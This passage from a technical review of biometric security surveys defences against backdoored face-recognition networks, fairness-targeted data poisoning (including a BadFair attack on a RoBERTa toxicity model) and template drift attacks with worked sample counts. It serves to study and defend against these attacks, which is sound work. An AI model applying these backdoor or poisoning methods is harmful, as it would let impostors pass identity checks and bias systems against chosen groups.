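False alarms are a bigger problem for a large training set. Suppose 2,500 photographs in a set of 5 million are poisoned, the lowest rate at which the attack on extractors worked. Even at the lower false alarm rate for faces, 1.2%, the vote would flag about 60,000 clean photographs, so only about 4% of the flagged ones would be poisoned.

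Voting among the models did no better than using the best one. On its own, GPT-4.1 caught every poisoned image and flagged no clean ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean images in one face collection and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. Voting protects a developer who cannot tell in advance which model is best. Newer models would probably do better.

Wahida and colleagues repair flagged images instead of discarding them. Software adjusts the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean photographs gives the right name. This succeeded for every poisoned image, but the researchers judged success with the same classifier that guided the adjustment. A developer who already has a classifier trained on clean data also has little need for the repair. In one face collection, the largest pixel change in each image averaged a third of the full range from black to white. The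 repair also needs the person's true name, which a developer doesn't have if the attacker has falsified the labels.

The developer has to assume that the trigger looks out of place. If the trigger is a real hat or pair of glasses in a real photograph, the image may contain nothing artificial for the models to detect. The test also covered only fixed lists of people.

Older filters such as activation clustering and spectral signatures run after a trial round of training. They examine the network's internal activity to find photographs that it processes differently from others labelled with the same name. Both need the training data and access to the network's internals. Unnervik and colleagues reviewed ten earlier defences, including these two, and listed none as tested on systems that compare people absent from the training data.

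A simpler precaution is to cap the number of photographs under any one name. Le Roux and colleagues recommend this, along with large datasets that include many people. In a set of 5 million photographs, a cap of 500 would keep the poison under any one name to at most 0.01% of the set, the rate at which their attack failed. The cap would not stop an attacker who spreads the poison over random names, and that attack usually still makes people who wear the trigger match one another.

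### Removing the names a network learns first

Le Roux and colleagues also tested a defence that acts during training, called Early Identity Pruning. They had noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns to recognise the trigger sooner than it learns faces, probably because a patch is a simpler pattern. The training software therefore records how often the network matches the photographs under each name to that name. Every 500 batches, it deletes the best-learned name from the training set, until it has deleted ten.

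They tested the method on five extractor architectures, all of the kind that compares people absent from the training data. The trigger had stopped working by batch 3,000 in every one, and the protected extractors were about as accurate as normally trained ones. The method also removed nine innocent people from a set of thousands. Anyone who reimplements it should follow the written description, because the published pseudocode deletes the name with the lowest accuracy, which would be the wrong one.

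The developer has to assume that the attacker used no more than ten names and that the network learns those names first. The second assumption may fail when a developer continues training an existing extractor, as Le Roux and colleagues did in their attack experiments. Such a network has already learned the clean names, so the poisoned one might not stand out. If the attacker spreads the poisoned data over random names, the developer has no single name to delete.

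### Inspecting and repairing a finished network

A customer who receives a finished network usually has no training images to filter, but can search the network for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, computes, for each name the network can output, the smallest change that would make the network give that name to every photograph. If one name needs a much smaller change than the others, a planted trigger is the likely reason. The method can miss a trigger that is spread over the whole image instead of being small and compact.

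Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, adapted the search for triggers to things people wear. They first computed a change to clean photographs that pushed the network towards one name. The change did not look like a real object, so they compared it with 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, fake moustaches, masks and bow ties. They then pasted each candidate onto test photographs where it fitted best and measured how often the network gave the suspected name.

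The method was tested on 50 such backdoors planted in networks trained on faces from YouTube videos. Its top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a search that tried every object in many positions. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the figure fell to 20%.

Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. In a test on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, the method flagged 94% of the poisoned networks and half of the clean ones. (The 94% is presumably an average, since a single run on ten networks cannot give that figure.) At these rates, if one network in a hundred were poisoned, only about 2% of the flagged networks would be. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors, meaning objects that push the network towards giving faces one name although nobody planned it. A customer would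 want to know about such a weakness, but rejecting every flagged network would mean turning away half of the honest suppliers.

The search also depends on a fixed list of names, which an extractor for unseen people doesn't have. A customer could search for a pattern that makes strangers match, but finding one would prove little, because some patterns do this to clean extractors too. Backdoors that make an extractor mistake one particular impostor for one particular victim are even harder to find by searching, because with 10,000 people there are about 100 million ordered pairs to try.

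Customers can also try to repair a network without identifying the trigger. Pruning removes neurons (the network's individual units) that respond abnormally. Fine-tuning continues the training on clean photographs to try to remove the network's response to the trigger. Both require access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuning also requires photographs that the customer trusts. According to Wahida and colleagues, many repairs of this kind reduce accuracy on clean images, especially with small datasets. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoors in some image classifiers but not others. They did not test face matching.

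### Comparing two networks

Unnervik and colleagues avoid looking inside the network. Their method, model pairing, gives the same photograph to two extractors from different sources and checks whether they agree. The two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges faces in its own way, but a simple linear map can translate one arrangement into the other. If the networks compute embeddings a and b, the agreement score is

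score = cos(Wa + c, b)

where software fits the matrix W and the vector c using unlabelled photographs. About 13,000 were enough, and the fitting took seconds. Suppose an impostor wears a trigger that makes one network compute the victim's embedding. The other network still computes the impostor's own embedding, the score falls below a threshold, and the system flags the photograph.

The researchers paired backdoored FaceNet networks with clean ones, with other backdoored ones and with InsightFace, a commonly used extractor. They set the threshold to flag a chosen share of clean photographs, then measured how many photographs with the trigger went undetected.

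| Backdoored FaceNet paired with | Trigger | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Large | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Clean FaceNet | Small | 47.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| InsightFace | Large | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% |
| InsightFace | Small | 80.0% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Large | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Small | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

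The method works well only for an operator who can tolerate false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a passport office with 10,000 applications a day would review 500 clean photographs. At 0.1% it would review ten, but most triggers would usually go undetected. Translating from FaceNet to InsightFace instead gave the worst result in the test, missing 12.8% of large triggers even at 5%. Better extractors would probably agree more closely on clean faces and allow a lower false-alarm rate. FaceNet was only about 86% accurate in this experiment, and the weaker network limits how well the pair performs.

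The last two rows of the table show that the method still worked at the 5% setting when both networks had backdoors. This counts against the objection by Le Roux and colleagues that the operator must know that one of the two networks is clean. The operator must still assume that the networks do not contain the same backdoor. Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee this, because the same poisoned photographs could have reached both if they trained on the same public collection.

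The evidence that the method works on unseen people is also partial. The clean photographs showed people the networks had not been trained on, but the impostors and victims came from FaceNet's training data. Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work as well when anyone can use the trigger, though they did not test this.

### Screening photographs at the time of use

Model pairing runs two networks on every incoming photograph, which roughly doubles the computing. Another method, STRIP, needs only one. It blends the incoming photograph with several clean ones and checks which names the network gives the blends. An ordinary face produces varied names, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the same one.

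An operator who uses STRIP has to assume that the trigger works on any face. If it works only with one impostor's face, blending the photograph with others may destroy the effect, and the photograph will pass as clean. STRIP also needs a model that chooses from a list of names, so it can't be applied directly to an extractor that computes only embeddings. Wahida and colleagues report that STRIP lowers accuracy on clean images by about 2% and struggles to detect natural-looking triggers.

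A vote among five models can screen photographs as they arrive. At the false alarm rates measured on faces, it would flag between 120 and 560 passport applicants a day. The passport office would also be sending every applicant's face to outside companies. An ordinary liveness check stops some triggers too, but it checks for signs of a fake face, so it may accept a real person with a false moustache.

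### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of these methods can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors every practical test must fail. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make a slight change to any input and so choose the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

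|P(test flags a backdoored network) − P(test flags a clean network)|

becomes negligible as the networks grow. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

The broadest version of the theorem applies when the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input and changes its answer when it finds one. Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier gives a different answer from the original. Seeing earlier altered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

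A customer who can read all the weights and the training data is harder to fool. The proof that a company can still hide a backdoor from such a customer covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random numbers. In the proof, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern encryption, are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. It does not cover face extractors, which have many layers that are all adjusted by training.

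Choudhary and colleagues later proved a similar result for backdoors in the final layers of trained image classifiers, a setting closer to real systems. On one of their three image collections, the backdoors worked at least 93% of the time, and three trigger-search methods, including Neural Cleanse, detected them little better than guessing would. But accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the larger losses. The proof also compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights. A customer who had the original weights could check for differences.

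Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish their backdoored networks from clean ones only slightly better than chance. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained. The backdoor key is a fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any input while barely changing the output. In a face system, the altered picture would still match the original, but the key would not by itself let one person match another.

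Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach a network which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and obtain a network that recognises the trigger. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail. The proof does not depend on the type of network, and experiments on four language models agreed with it.

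The theorem requires the defender to have many examples already sorted into those with the trigger and those without. A company that has never noticed an attack has no such examples, so Kaneko's result helps mainly after an incident, when investigators have collected suspicious photographs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can try to make a backdoor harmless even if it is impossible to find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

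One method for removing backdoors builds on an old idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user chooses a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Corrupting the answer for one particular x and y doesn't help an attacker, because the program receives randomized inputs instead of that pair.

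Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise any backdoor when the correct answers follow certain known patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. They also showed that no method can work without some assumption about the correct answers. Nobody has shown that face recognition follows such a pattern. Adding a random image to a photograph of a face does not produce two other faces whose identities could be combined to identify the first.

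An easier defence to apply is to add random noise to the photograph and take a majority vote over the system's answers for many noisy copies. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor to withstand it, and enough noise to overcome a strong backdoor may make the system useless for ordinary faces. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the answers for a whole group of similar inputs, so that most of the noisy copies also give the wrong answer.

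### Controlling where data and models come from

Some precautions against backdoors do not require detecting them. Unnervik and colleagues list four ways a backdoor can get in: through rented computers, a third-party dataset, a third-party pretrained model, or a malicious member of the development team. A backdoor in a pretrained model can survive fine-tuning.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest verifying training done on rented computers. The company running the computers provides a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure, and the random numbers come either from the customer or from several independent servers that generate them together. This blocks the attack that tampers only with random numbers. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself, and the customer has to know which procedure to ask for, which rules out most buyers of finished products.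 A network trained on poisoned photographs would also pass if the company followed the procedure.

Developers also have to control the training data. They can record who supplied each part of a collection, limit the number of photographs per name, and store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the files after checking them. If a hash computed before the next training run differs from the stored one, the files have changed. This exposes later tampering but not poison that was already in the files when the developer first hashed them.

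A licensing office that buys a finished product does not control the data or the training, but it does control how people enrol. If staff take every photograph themselves and ask applicants to remove stickers, patterned glasses and anything else unusual, an insider cannot easily enrol wearing a trigger, and an accomplice gains little by wearing it later. These measures do not stop a backdoor that makes one impostor match a particular victim, or a poisoned liveness check that accepts a printed picture of someone who enrolled honestly. Against these attacks, the office depends on how well its supplier controlled the training data and the people who handled it.

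## Poisoning meant to make a model biased

An attack on fairness poisons training data to make a model less accurate for a chosen group while keeping its overall accuracy high. This is possible because the group may be small. If accuracy falls from 100% to 60% for a group that makes up 1% of the test photographs, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

### How it differs from accidents and ordinary backdoors

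The same errors can arise by accident, for instance when the training data has too few photographs of a group. An ordinary backdoor is deliberate but tends to affect every group alike. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, planted one in a face network and found that the trigger succeeded on 99.1% to 99.7% of faces in each of four racial groups.

An attacker can bias a model without using a trigger, so that the errors appear on ordinary photographs. The attacker can also plant a group-specific trigger, which makes the model fail for one group, but only when the trigger is present.

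| Kind of fault | Gap between groups on ordinary inputs | Gap when a trigger is present | Somebody wanted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental bias | Yes | No trigger exists | No |
| Ordinary backdoor | No | Little or none | No |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Yes | No trigger exists | Yes |
| Group-specific trigger | Little or none | Yes | Yes |

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest two motives for making a model biased. Someone might profit from skewed loan decisions, or might make a government agency's model unfair to discredit the agency. An attacker with the second motive wants people to discover the bias.

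### How false records move a boundary

A loan model learns from past applicants whether to approve or refuse new ones. If each past applicant is a dot on a sheet of paper, training draws a line that separates approvals from refusals with as few mistakes as possible. In the anchoring attack that Mehrabi and colleagues designed, the attacker picks a woman whose application was rightly approved and adds false records of very similar women, all marked as refused.

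Training gives a false record the same weight as a genuine one. Suppose ten genuine approvals of women and fifteen false refusals lie in the same small area. A line that approves all of them makes fifteen mistakes, and a line that refuses them all makes ten. Training therefore moves the line to refuse them all, and the model will also refuse later applicants who resemble these women. The attacker does the reverse for men by adding false approvals next to men who were refused.

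Poisoning aimed at one group leaves other people unaffected only if that group occupies its own region of the model's feature space. Where men and women are thoroughly mixed, moving the decision boundary harms both. A model that receives sex as an input can always separate them, but a face recogniser receives only pixels and must learn the difference from them.

### Experiments on tables of personal records

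Most of the early experiments used tabular data, meaning rows of facts about people, and had a model predict a yes or a no. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, used artificial data and COMPAS, records on 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, from which the model predicted who would be rearrested within two years. Software adjusted one false record at a time, in whatever direction most increased the chosen group's disadvantage.

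The attack widened the gap between groups in every setting, and more so where the groups already differed. It also worked when the attacker built the false records against a substitute model. Once more than about 20% of the data was poisoned, though, accuracy sometimes fell far enough for a developer to notice easily. False records designed against one simple type of model had less effect on decision trees and random forests. A conventional poisoning attack, aimed only at accuracy, affected fairness much less.

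Mehrabi and colleagues also found that attacks designed to reduce a model's accuracy are ineffective at reducing its fairness. They measured fairness by gender on COMPAS and two other datasets, used to predict credit risk and cocaine use. Their strongest attack let the attacker choose how much to damage accuracy and how much to damage fairness.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, used the same three tasks to test what they call the Proportional Fairness Attack. It adds real people's records with a false outcome that always matches their group, so that advantaged people get the favourable outcome and disadvantaged people the other. The reason this works is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a simple model that scores each outcome y for a person of group s with other facts x₁ to xₖ:

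score(y) = P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₖ | y)

Suppose the data holds 100 approvals and 100 refusals, and half of each are men. The attacker adds 100 approved men and 100 refused women. Men now make up 75% of approvals and 25% of refusals, so being a man favours approval by 3 to 1, whereas before it made no difference. With four times as many false records, the ratio is 9 to 1. Chan and Tong proved that with enough false records, the model's decisions depend only on a person's group.

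They measured the gap as the difference between groups in the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever was larger. The table compares their attack with the random version of the anchoring attack, both against logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions. There were as many poisoned records as clean ones, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Task | Anchoring: accuracy lost | Anchoring: gap added | Proportional: accuracy lost | Proportional: gap added |
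|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 6.5 | 37.0 | 23.5 | 82.8 |
| Drug use | 14.5 | 43.9 | 24.4 | 83.4 |
| Rearrest | 13.4 | 66.5 | 28.1 | 77.0 |

At this budget, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points across four types of model and three tasks, so Chan and Tong are wrong to describe the effect as minimal. An extremely biased model can't be accurate unless the true outcomes also differ sharply between the groups. On the COMPAS data, a model that predicted from gender alone would be right about 51% of the time, so any developer who checked would reject it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could more realistically aim for a smaller gap between groups.

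### Poisoning a small group of faces

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) came closer to biometrics in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* by using photographs from UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled by age, race and gender. The task was still gender classification, not identity matching. They took a network that others had trained on general images and trained it further on 7,000 faces. The attacker could not see this training set but had a separate set of similar photographs, and could only add pictures with the wrong gender label.

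In one test, the attacker chose subgroups by race and age band. Accuracy for the most vulnerable subgroup, Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2%, presumably in a separate attack on them. The fall to 60% may be based on very few people, because the largest drop was exactly 40 points whether the attacker added half as many false pictures as the subgroup had, the same number or twice as many. That would be expected if the test set contained only five or ten such people.

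The attack was usually stronger when software chose the subgroup by looking for faces that a network represents as similar. When the whole network was retrained, adding 29 photographs, about 0.4% of the training set, raised the error rate for one subgroup by 50 percentage points. The average increase across five subgroups was 38.5 points.

Accuracy for everyone else fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points in those attacks. The clean network was 96.3% accurate, so errors rose from about 3.7% to 6.6%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably investigate. When only the last layer was retrained, accuracy for everyone else fell by 0.3 points, though the clean network was also less accurate, at 84.6%.

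Filters for poisoned data did not reliably help. Activation clustering, which looks for photographs that a network processes unusually, caught every poisoned photograph in one test but also removed about a quarter of the data. The subgroup's loss shrank only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and other people lost 3.8 points. TRIM, which discards the training examples the model fits worst, undid the damage completely for one subgroup but slightly increased it for another.

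Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods are inherently vulnerable. If a training set of n examples contains k separate subgroups, and the method decides about each from that subgroup's own examples, then at most n/k poisoned examples are enough to change the model more often than not. With 7,000 photographs and 100 subgroups, that is at most 70. The proof covers defences that run without human help. A developer can still defend against the attack with a carefully labelled test set that includes the targeted subgroup, but someone must first identify that subgroup as a possible target.

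### Triggers that work on one group

A test set that includes every group will still miss a group-specific trigger if none of its pictures contain the trigger. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) showed this for text. Its models sorted online comments into toxic and harmless, and the attack was meant to let toxic comments about Jewish people through when a trigger was present. Before poisoning, a language model called RoBERTa was 89.3% accurate, with a gap of 2.7 points between the groups. Poisoning 15% of the training data gave the following results.

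| Attack | Accuracy, no trigger | Gap, no trigger | Trigger works on target group | Trigger works on others | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels only | 71.2% | 75.8 points | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.9 points | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.2 points | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

Without the trigger, the BadFair model looks almost as fair as the clean one. The comparison puts the attack that uses only false labels at a disadvantage, because Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a far smaller share of their data and did much less damage to overall accuracy.

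Limiting a trigger to one group takes extra work. When Xue and colleagues poisoned only comments about the target group, the trigger worked on 97.6% of those comments and 97.4% of the others, because the model associated the trigger itself with the false label. They had to include examples that taught the model to ignore the trigger for everyone else. Similar attacks on tweets, with women as the target group, and on news stories produced gaps of 49 to 79 points between the target group and others.

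Two detectors that search a finished model for triggers missed 44 and 41 of 50 BadFair models, but at most five of 50 models with ordinary backdoors. This is probably because they look for a change that pushes all inputs towards one answer, and the BadFair trigger affects only some inputs. Searching each group separately classified 70% of 20 models correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 17, so the evidence for this defence is weak.

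Further training may not remove such a trigger. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, designed one for models that take both images and text, and tested it on medical images. After two rounds of training on new tasks, the gap it caused was still above 27 points, while the gaps caused by BadFair and TrojFair, a similar attack on image classifiers, had fallen to single digits. Mixing old training examples into the new rounds, a common way to keep a model from forgetting, made the surviving bias worse.

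### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a face or voice matcher to make it work worse for one group. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with fingerprints. One of the closest studies, *Robust Fair Clustering* (2022), attacked software that sorts face photographs into clusters, but its groups were defined by lighting and elevation, not by kinds of people.

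Chen and colleagues tested whether the trigger in their face network affected database searches. With the trigger present, the first result had the attribute the attacker had targeted in 55.8% of searches, compared with 11.7% for a clean network. They did not break this result down by group, and their figures by race come from a classifier that predicted race. The clean network ranked the right person first in only 50.9% of searches, far less often than any police system does.

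The results for classifiers may not carry over, because a matcher has no fixed answers, such as "approve" or "refuse", that false labels could train it to give. An attacker would have to change how close together the extractor places different members of the group. Accidentally mixing several people under one name in the training data makes false matches more likely, which suggests that this is possible. The attacker would need only a small effect, because at a strict threshold even a slight rise in the scores between strangers multiplies their false matches. The number of poisoned photographs needed is unknown.

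### Exploiting a classifier without tampering

An attacker can also use demographic information that is already in a model. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, did this with a widely available filter for sexual and violent images. Without changing the filter's training data or weights, they used software to search for a single overlay that, when placed on any face, would make the filter tend to label one group "unsafe" and another "normal".

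In three runs, the filter then distinguished Black faces from white ones with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. It distinguished men from women, and people under 25 from people over 25, with 64% to 66% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Each search took about five hours and on the order of ten million queries.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, but nobody planted the behaviour, and the experiment does not show that the filter makes more mistakes with either group. The method also doesn't depend on demographic bias, since it made a network trained only on handwritten digits tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. An overlay that brings out differences in skin brightness might explain much of the result for ethnicity.

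Fairer training would therefore not necessarily prevent this misuse. Cerreta and Costa think that limiting repeated queries could make it much harder, but they did not test any limits or attack a matcher. Extractors do contain this kind of information, since Dooley and colleagues could usually recover gender from the last layers of standard extractors.

### The same gap by accident and by attack

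Two licensing offices could find that their systems falsely match East African women ten times as often as other applicants, one because its supplier trained on too few such women and the other because somebody at its supplier deliberately filed photographs of different women under the same names. Comparing the error rates would not reveal which system was poisoned. Solans and colleagues note that careless labelling can do the same damage as an attack, so even finding the false labels would not prove that somebody planted them.

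The pattern of errors gives some evidence of whether a bias was planted. Many commercial algorithms have shown high false match rates for East African women, so a similar gap in another model is more likely to be an accident. A gap that affects one narrow subgroup and spares people who look similar is more suspicious. But an attacker who chooses the easiest target may well pick a group that the model already represents poorly, and the result will look like neglect.

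The training data is more informative. Accidental label errors should be spread over many sources or have an ordinary cause, such as blurred pictures or a faulty data-cleaning program. An attacker's errors are more likely to come from one contributor or to have arrived together. The supplier can retrain the model without the suspect photographs and see whether the gap closes. If it does, that would show that the photographs caused the gap, but not that anyone intended it.

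A trigger would be stronger evidence of poisoning, because a gap that widens sharply when people wear one particular object is hard to explain by a shortage of photographs. It isn't conclusive, since some networks respond to an object this way by accident.

Investigators also have to allow for how rare attacks are. If one in 1,000 such gaps came from an attack, a clue ten times as likely after an attack as after an accident would raise the probability of an attack to only about 1%. Intent is therefore easier to establish from access logs, file histories and messages than from the model. An office should be wary of a supplier that blames sabotage without such records, because the supplier would otherwise have to admit carelessness.

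### Whether the remedy differs

As with accidental bias, the office can immediately raise the threshold and review earlier matches of the women affected. Repairing the model is harder, because a method that reduces accidental bias can make the effects of poisoning worse.

Two studies of voice matching reduced accidental gaps in accuracy between men and women. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving fairness in speaker verification via Group-adapted Fusion Network*, showed that models trained on too few speakers of one gender did worse on that gender, and reduced the gap by 20% to 25% with a new design. Jin, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Reweighting for Speaker Verification Fairness*, made training concentrate on the recordings that the model handled worst. The difference in equal error rate between men and women fell from 0.70 to 0.58 percentage points. The equal error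 rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

Poisoned examples are often among those that a model handles worst, since their labels are wrong, so training that concentrates on the worst-handled examples would strengthen the attack. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, address this problem for shared training, in which several participants train one model on their own data. Their method gives more weight to participants with high losses, but only up to a limit. In their analysis, the remaining harm is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so halving that share cuts the harm to a quarter. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes another defence for shared training, cites an attack that widened the gap between groups by 90% and that an existing fairness method failed to contain.

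The supplier could also wrongly suspect an attack and discard the examples that the model fits worst. This would probably remove many genuine photographs of the under-represented women and widen the gap.

Adding correctly labelled photographs of the group from a trusted source should help in both cases. Jagielski and colleagues found that the damage depended on the ratio of poisoned pictures to genuine ones in the subgroup, and halving that ratio reduced the average loss from 38.5 to 24.4 points. However, new photographs don't reliably remove a group-specific trigger or stop an attacker who can still reach the data. After an attack, the supplier also has to close the attacker's route to the data, discard everything the attacker supplied and check every other model trained on it. The office has to find out whether anyone used the extra false matches to obtain a licence in another woman's name.

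## Stored templates corrupted by automatic updates

A person's template can come to match somebody else even if the training data is clean and the feature extractor never changes. Many systems update templates after enrolment by adding new samples as people use them. An attacker who gets a system to accept the wrong samples can gradually change a template until it matches the attacker's own face. This form of template poisoning needs only access to the sensor, whereas replacing a stored record directly needs access to the database.

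### Why systems change the record

A template records someone's biometric traits on the day they enrolled and becomes less accurate as they change, which researchers call template ageing. It is fastest in behavioural biometrics, such as keystroke dynamics, which recognises people by the timing of their key presses. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, recorded 85 people typing 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. Four matching methods had equal error rates of 14.6% to 27.2% when the template came from the same week, and 25.5% to 37.1% when it was seven weeks old.

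Typing can also change without becoming harder to recognise. In *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026) analysed 133 people who typed one phrase over 110 days, and found significant changes in timing for two thirds of them. Yet the error rate of a simple matcher stayed at about 18.5% for 90 days, although the same type of matcher got worse in the eight-week study. Operators therefore have to test a system on its own users to find out whether it needs updates.

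Fingerprints and faces age more slowly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that followed the fingerprints of more than 15,000 people for up to twelve years and found little loss of accuracy when image quality was controlled. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) reports small shifts in face templates that add up over long periods and can bring scores close to the threshold. A beard, new glasses or strong sunlight can make a new photograph differ from the enrolled one more than several years of ageing would.

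### Supervised and unsupervised updates

An update is supervised if the system gets extra evidence of identity before it changes the template, and unsupervised if a good match is enough. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) gives Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, as an example of supervised updating, because users have to enter their PIN or password first. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*, a user who has become hard to recognise can choose to improve recognition, which adds another face template.

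Apple's Face ID updates its stored data in two ways. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, after a successful match the phone may keep the new data, if its quality is good enough, for a limited number of further matches. If the phone narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds that data to the enrolled data. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives shaving off a full beard as an example of a change that requires the passcode. Apple says its fingerprint sensor also keeps extending the stored map of a finger as people use it.

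Unsupervised updating is more convenient, but the system uses the template to decide whether a sample is genuine, then uses accepted samples to change the template. A false match, even an accidental one, can therefore affect later decisions.

Designers often require a closer match to update a template than to log in. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* explains that a very conservative update threshold is meant to keep impostors' samples out of the stored set. Lovisotto and colleagues, however, say that products generally use the same threshold for both, because a stricter update threshold would make the template slower to follow real changes in the user's biometric features.

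### How far accepted samples can move a template

Suppose a system stores the mean c of n embeddings. It measures the distance between embeddings instead of their cosine similarity, and accepts a new sample x if it lies within a distance r of c. It then includes x in the mean:

c′ = (n × c + x) / (n + 1) = c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

The sample is at most r away from c, so the mean moves by at most r/(n + 1). The next accepted sample can move it by at most r/(n + 2), because the mean now contains one more sample. After i accepted samples,

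distance moved ≤ r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

An attacker whose embedding starts at distance D from the template only has to move the mean by D − r, because the system accepts the attacker's face once the mean is within r of its embedding.

In this example, r is 0.96, almost exactly the limit that Lovisotto and colleagues used with the extractor FaceNet, and D is 1.40. Embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart when they are at right angles, so 1.40 is typical of two unrelated people. The mean has to move by 0.44, or 0.458 times r. With n = 10, the fractions 1/11 to 1/16 add up to only 0.452, and adding 1/17 brings the total to 0.511, so the attacker needs at least seven accepted samples. With n = 100, the fractions start at 1/101, and the attacker needs at least 59.

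Nelson and Joseph derived the logarithmic bound in 2006 for software that looks for unusual network traffic. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave another proof and also analyzed systems that discard old samples. If a system always keeps the number at n, each new sample can move the mean by r/n, however many came before, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of new samples instead of its logarithm.

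The table applies this arithmetic to an attacker at distance 1.40 under several update rules. The login limit is 0.96 except in the third row.

| Update rule | Samples needed, n = 10 | Samples needed, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every sample | 7 | 59 |
| Keep the number of samples at n | 5 | 46 |
| Keep every sample, limit of 0.70 for logins and updates | 19 | 173 |
| Keep every sample, but update only within 0.48 of the mean | 16 | 151 |
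| Keep every sample, but update only within 0.96 of the original template | 9 | 85 |

The number of samples in the template matters most, because an attacker must supply about ten times as many samples to corrupt a template that holds ten times as many. A system should therefore collect plenty of samples at enrolment, when it can check who is supplying them, and keep them for a long time. Tightening the limit for both logins and updates also helps, because the mean must move further and each update moves it less.

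Comparing updates with the original template adds little protection if the limit is as loose as the login limit. The mean can still move far enough for the attacker's face to match it, and the minimum number of samples the attacker needs rises only from seven to nine. Keeping the mean within 0.44 of the original would stop this attacker, but it would also block legitimate changes larger than that.

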